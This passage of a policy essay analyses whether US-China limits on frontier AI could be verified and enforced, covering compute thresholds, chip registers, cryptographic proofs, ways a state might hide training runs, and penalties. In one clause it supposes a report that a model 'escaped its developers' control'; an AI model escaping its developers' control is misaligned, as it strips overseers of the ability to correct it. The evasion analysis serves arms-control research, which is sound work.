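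For the same reason, informal talks can't do what a treaty might. A working phone line and a shared definition of an incident could help a great deal to prevent misunderstandings, but talking does little to change the incentive if each country is building systems it can't control because it fears the other will get there first. McGuire accepts a dialogue on safety but wants to combine it with "maximum pressure" through export controls, until China fears American AI enough to accept limits. He thinks China would then comply because it feared detection and reprisal. Yet he also says an agreement would be impossible to verify, so he seems to be relying on superior American AI to detect violations. Pressure would also give Beijing more reason to think the limits were meant to keep it behind.

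### What could reveal a rival's intentions

Governments usually get the best evidence of bad faith too late, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Before an agreement, each government has to judge the other mainly by its behaviour, and some behaviour is much more informative than the rest.

What matters is whether a cheat would act differently from an honest partner. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China would keep a particular agreement. If China endorses a principle that nobody can verify, they have learned nothing, because a government would do that whether or not it planned to cheat. Now suppose China is asked to admit inspectors to a large data centre, and that an honest Chinese government would agree 60 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 15 per cent. If it agrees, the chance that it is honest rises to 80 per cent. If it refuses,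 the chance falls only to 32 per cent, since honest governments also have secrets to protect. (These figures are invented, and real officials would argue about every one of them.)

By this standard, the statements from Washington and Shenzhen reveal almost nothing about either government. An alert through the new channel would reveal more if it embarrassed the sender, for example if China reported that one of its own models had escaped its developers' control. Sending engineers to the dialogue with real test results would also reveal more. A limit that Congress wrote into law would be more convincing than a president's promise, because the next president could not drop it alone.

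A government that meant to cheat could imitate some of these signals by reporting a small incident to hide a large one, or by opening one data centre to inspectors while breaking the agreement at another. Signals are more credible when they require a sacrifice, but that sacrifice may also make an honest government slow to send them. Even a correct reading of the signals would apply only to the leaders in power at the time.

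## Whether limits on AI could be checked and enforced against a rival that meant to evade them

The United States and China can't be sure of each other's intentions, so a limit on AI would have to work even if one of them signed it in bad faith. Whether it could work depends partly on how easily others can observe the technology. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they couldn't show whether Soviet fermenters were growing pathogens for weapons.

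### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author, and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have tried to explain why rivals manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They rate each technology on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. The second, integration, is how many different uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. If it has many, inspectors checking one use will see much else, so close monitoring reveals more secrets.

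Rivals are least likely to reach a treaty when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. They then need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

| Technology | Are military and civilian uses easy to tell apart? | Is it woven into the economy and armed forces? | What states agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
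| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first checked by satellite |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspectors |
| Production of nuclear material | No | No | Peaceful use only, with intensive inspections |
| Chemicals | No | In industry, much less in armies | Ban on weapons, with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | No | Yes | Ban on weapons, without inspections |
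| AI | No | Yes | No limits |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Five spent time in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and an inspection close enough to do so could expose military secrets. These included drones and cyber weapons, but only biotechnology became subject to an arms-control treaty while it was there. In a chapter of RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they put AI in the dead zone too. Software that picks out vehicles in a photograph works in much the same way whether it is counting delivery vans or tanks. An inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which it was built to find might also learn how to fool it.

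The theory therefore predicts that a ban on military AI would fail. That prediction rests on very few cases, and although Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies on fixed criteria, they already knew which ones had ended up with treaties. The prediction also applies less well to a treaty that covers every large AI project, whether military or civilian, because inspectors would only have to tell large projects from small ones. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, places the computing behind the most advanced AI between missiles and biotechnology. Thousands of advanced chips make a big installation that uses a lot of power and is fairly easy to see. But the same installation may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the army, so inspectors could still learn a lot that had nothing to do with the treaty.

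A technology can also move out of the dead zone or avoid it. In the early 1960s American analysts struggled to tell Soviet space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so the difference was obvious. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to make a similar change in AI by requiring military systems to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. They expect companies to join for government contracts and access to markets. Those incentives might work on companies, but a government that meant to cheat could leave the watermark off the systems it wanted to hide.

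### What an evader would have to hide

Daley tests these ideas on a rule about training runs, in which chips adjust the billions of numbers inside an AI model until it performs well. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any run that used more than a set amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Each would also have to let the other monitor the run. The rule would give each country warning of what the other was about to have, but it wouldn't stop either from building anything.

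Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, roughly thirty times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. The time a secret run would need depends on how many chips the evader can hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how hard data centres of different sizes would be to find. The table below combines these estimates with the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming that a run achieves half the chip's maximum speed. It includes a lower threshold of 10²⁴ for comparison.

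| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could outsiders find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | 4 months | With difficulty |

A government would need at least 10,000 of these chips, or a smaller number of newer ones, to break the higher limit within a few months. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts with cooling, about as much as a sizeable factory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site that big. This seems a little optimistic for a large country with thousands of sizeable factories, especially as inspectors still don't know exactly where Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is.

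The chips may be better evidence, because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print these processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

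Chips that already exist are harder to trace, and China makes some of its own. A truthful Chinese register would have to include any chips that companies had obtained in breach of American export controls. Listing them would expose the smugglers and might prompt the United States to shut them down, so even a Chinese government that meant to keep the agreement would have a reason to leave those chips out. American inspectors who found unregistered chips could not easily tell whether China was hiding a forbidden training run or protecting its suppliers.

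A secret run also needs skilled people, who could give it away. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and cite an Amazon research director who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to build a leading model, even with a huge budget. If 50 of those 150 stopped publishing and changing jobs, foreign intelligence might well notice. Any of them might also defect, as Pasechnik did from the Soviet biological weapons programme. But that programme employed far more people than a training run would, across dozens of institutes, and seventeen years still passed before he exposed it.

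An evader might prefer to use a known data centre and lie about the work done there. It could say that the chips were answering customers' questions (inference) when they were training a new model. Satellite photographs wouldn't help much, because inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

### The checks that researchers have proposed

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction, so their draft agreement is far stricter than a duty to declare. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

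To make those limits checkable, the draft would bring nearly all AI chips under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of these groups, with serial numbers where possible, and would then update it every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a declared job to check whether it gave the declared result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

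Some of these measures would work with existing technology. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that allow inference but make large training runs impractical. A requirement to declare large training runs could use the same register and measurements, with a much higher limit.

The draft is weaker on challenge inspections. It gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each inspection requires the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so the accused government could veto it. No single government has that power under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

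Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest a way round both the veto and governments' unwillingness to demand such inspections. Unusual readings from power grids or chips would trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. They studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties and recommend continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backstop. They also identify pay as a practical difficulty, since international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

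*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues) published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, divides verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements still need research and testing. The table applies the three approaches to the declared-run rule, with examples from other proposals.

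| Approach | Example | What it could miss | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Inspectors, auditors, protected whistleblowers | Sites and people that the government keeps out of reach | Long used for other technologies |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a chip did the declared work | Chips that nobody declared | Works now on a limited scale for less sensitive work |
| Infrastructure | Chip registers, power and network measurements, monitoring built into chips | Smuggled chips, and tampering by a skilled state | Measurements possible now; secure chips perhaps years away |

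The most novel of these methods is proof. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and convince another party that the result is genuine, without showing it the data. If China trained a model on secret data, for example, American officials could learn that the run had stayed below the limit, but little else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says that recent Nvidia chips already allow this for work of low sensitivity, but that highly sensitive work will need serious investment in security.

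Even a perfect proof about one chip can't reveal an undeclared chip in a warehouse. Proofs therefore depend on a complete register of chips, which depends on inspectors, customs records and spies. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had excellent records of the fuel they knew about but missed the electromagnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic overall. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Chips that report securely on their own use may take longer. Drawing on an earlier study, Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development before such chips could resist a capable state that feared getting caught, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025.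 They say that until such chips are ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips in use would have to be turned off.

Better chips won't show whether a model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can measure a physical quantity and compare it with a standard, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nothing comparable can reveal harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. The declared-run rule counts operations because inspectors can count them, even though the underlying concern is harmful behaviour.

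### Monitoring that exposes more secrets

Daley agrees that monitoring large runs is reasonable for now, but he objects that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A monitor who receives only brief reports on chip use could combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a war. AI makes such inferences easier, and the monitor can keep the data and analyse it again with next year's models.

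A government that fears spying will release less data. The other side will then be less sure that this government is complying, and politicians who dislike the agreement will demand more access, which will make the government more afraid of spying. In early 1963, for example, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Daley says that neither came from a seismologist.

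Daley's main remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from all other information. The inspected government could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Cryptographic proofs could help, but Daley says nobody has shown that the separation would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. No such arrangement could limit what a rival's spies learned elsewhere.

Chinese officials would have another reason to worry about a register of data centres. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to attack in a crisis, and they count this as an advantage because it would deter cheating. But Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is meant to prevent this kind of vulnerability, and a government that intended to comply would have just as much reason to fear it as one that planned to cheat.

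### Better algorithms and copied models

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker every year because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that once needed 10,000 H100s for four months would then need only about 120 for the same period, few enough to hide without much trouble.

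Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but it would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities, and then home computers. The evader may also know of an improvement that the other side has missed, and could then stay under the limit and still build what the limit was supposed to reveal.

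Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training and better chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions. Many would presumably work much less well than counting chips, because a few people can do this research on a modest computer in what looks like an ordinary office. A research ban would bring back the worst features of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose drafters gave up on banning research.

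A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, so a violator that promised to destroy an illegal model could never prove that it had destroyed every copy. The Soviet Union could cut up missiles in front of American inspectors, but deleting a file in front of them would show only that one copy was gone. Inspectors might still notice a hidden model if it served many users, because that takes a lot of chips, but a small military team could run it on far fewer.

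Existing models matter more than they did when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote its draft. Scher and colleagues thought then that such models could do little to help create more powerful ones. But in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research. According to the Institute for Progress, the letter implies that those companies are close to fully automating such research. With that automation, a government could make progress in secret by running lawful models on research problems, without starting a training run that it had to declare. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without new training by using more compute when they answer a question.

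A declaration rule would still have some use today, since the biggest training runs need enormous computing clusters. But a rule agreed in 2027 might reveal much less by 2031, even if both governments obeyed it.

### A penalty large and fast enough

Researchers have written much more about detecting violations than about punishing them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, lists responses to non-compliance among the questions for future work. Iklé complained of the same neglect in 1961.

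The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the more severe the penalty must be. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a large enough gain made cheating worthwhile even when detection was certain, unless the monitoring state checked more often.

A heavier penalty would help only if other governments could still impose it after the run was over. They might not be able to if the new model gave its owner a decisive lead. The threat of later punishment would then be nearly useless, and those governments would have to stop the run before it finished. Daley similarly argues that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

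Much depends on whether AI can give a country a decisive lead. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI can cancel nuclear deterrence. He argues that no AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and other tricks. In that case, even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a violator would remain vulnerable to pressure after winning the AI race. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, and a leader who expected a decisive lead would be tempted to cheat whether or not Fearon was right.

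No existing international body could impose a penalty on the United States or China. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't punish violations itself and has to refer them to the Security Council, where both countries have vetoes. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the executive council could call for sanctions, but only by consensus. In practice, each government would have to punish the other itself.

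The draft would let a government with credible evidence of a serious violation take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, normally after trying sanctions first. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. It is hard to believe that either China or the United States would keep that promise while the other's missiles were landing on its soil, so each would doubt that the other would dare to strike.

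Sabotage by computer is a more believable threat because it is less likely to kill people. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for dominance. This would not need a treaty and could work in days. But the saboteur has to know where the training run is. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centres, which a declaration rule would need it to disclose, and it might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

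Export controls are safer but slower. They stop a country from getting new chips, but the chips it already has keep working for several years, much longer than a secret training run would take. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to comply. The United States could offer to relax them in return for compliance and restore them after a violation, though McGuire and Dodge would object that this gives China the chips it needs to catch up. The leverage would also depend on other suppliers. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

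China can also impose economic costs. In response to American tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and the supply to the United States fell. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that Washington was still trying to restore normal shipments after the September 2026 summit. The threat of similar restrictions might deter American cheating better than any inspection clause, though imposing them would also hurt Chinese exporters.

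Scher and colleagues also mention an automatic penalty. Chips could stop working unless both governments regularly renewed permission, or each government could hold a switch that shut down the other's data centres. A violator would then lose its computers without anyone organising sanctions. But it would keep any secret chips that lacked these controls, and an honest country would be giving its rival the power to switch off part of its economy. I expect both militaries would refuse.

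The most credible threat is that the injured country will resume racing. It would need nobody's permission, and a government that has fallen behind will want to race anyway. In Iklé's terms, this only restores the balance and doesn't punish the violator. How well the threat works depends on what the agreement had stopped. Under the declaration rule, both countries would still be training models, so the victim of a secret run would have lost some warning but not its own progress. If the United States is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates, a hidden four-month run might still leave China behind. Under a cap that held both countries at the same level, the same run would put the violator ahead, and the victim would need months to catch up even if its chips and staff were ready.

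A country that is ahead can also make this threat more effectively than one that is behind. If the agreement collapsed, China might lose the race that the cap had halted, while the United States might be glad to resume it. China would therefore need some other guarantee that the United States would comply.

### Which promises need checking

Verification matters most when secret cheating by one government would hurt another that keeps its promise, though for some promises about AI the harm would be small.

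| Promise | Harm to the honest side if the other cheats | Verification needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert the other side to AI incidents | It misses a warning that it would not have had anyway | None |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Little from keeping its own promise | None to make the promise worthwhile |
| Declare large training runs | It gives warnings and receives none | Chip registers and some monitoring of use |
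| Cap the size of training runs | It may fall behind for good | Near-complete registers, constant monitoring and fast penalties |
| Halt progress, including research | It may fall behind for good | All of that, plus checks on researchers |

An incident channel can help even if one government uses it dishonestly, as long as nobody treats silence as proof that nothing has gone wrong. The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch is similar. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be tempted to automate its response, and outsiders could not rule this out without seeing its most secret command systems. But the other government would still be safer with humans in charge of its own weapons, so it gives up little by making the promise and has no reason to break it just because its rival has.

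This is also why such promises constrain so little. A declaration rule would require more, but a government that discovered it had been cheated would have lost some secrets and some warning time, which it could probably survive. The rule would appeal less to a country that hoped to build a lasting lead in secret. Daley accepts that the leading country might then refuse to join, and that no monitoring system can create a shared interest.

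A cap on AI would be the hardest test of the sceptics' case. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which quotes him, concludes that a deal will succeed only if each side can tell that the other is keeping it. Detecting violations might not be enough, since North Korea's were detected early and it still built a bomb.

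Experts disagree about whether the current US-China talks should work towards an agreement that needs verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no arms-control bargain and no discussion of export controls. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the talks to prepare verification measures. A modest exchange is more likely to continue if relations worsen, but if a crisis made both governments want a cap, they would have no tested way to verify it.

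Joint tests of monitoring equipment might be a reasonable compromise, because engineers can learn what a device detects and what information it leaks before anyone agrees to a limit. Seismologists from rival countries spent two decades doing something similar for nuclear tests, and their methods later became part of the global monitoring network. Daley thinks an AI version would need short cycles that its members could keep revising, and it could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
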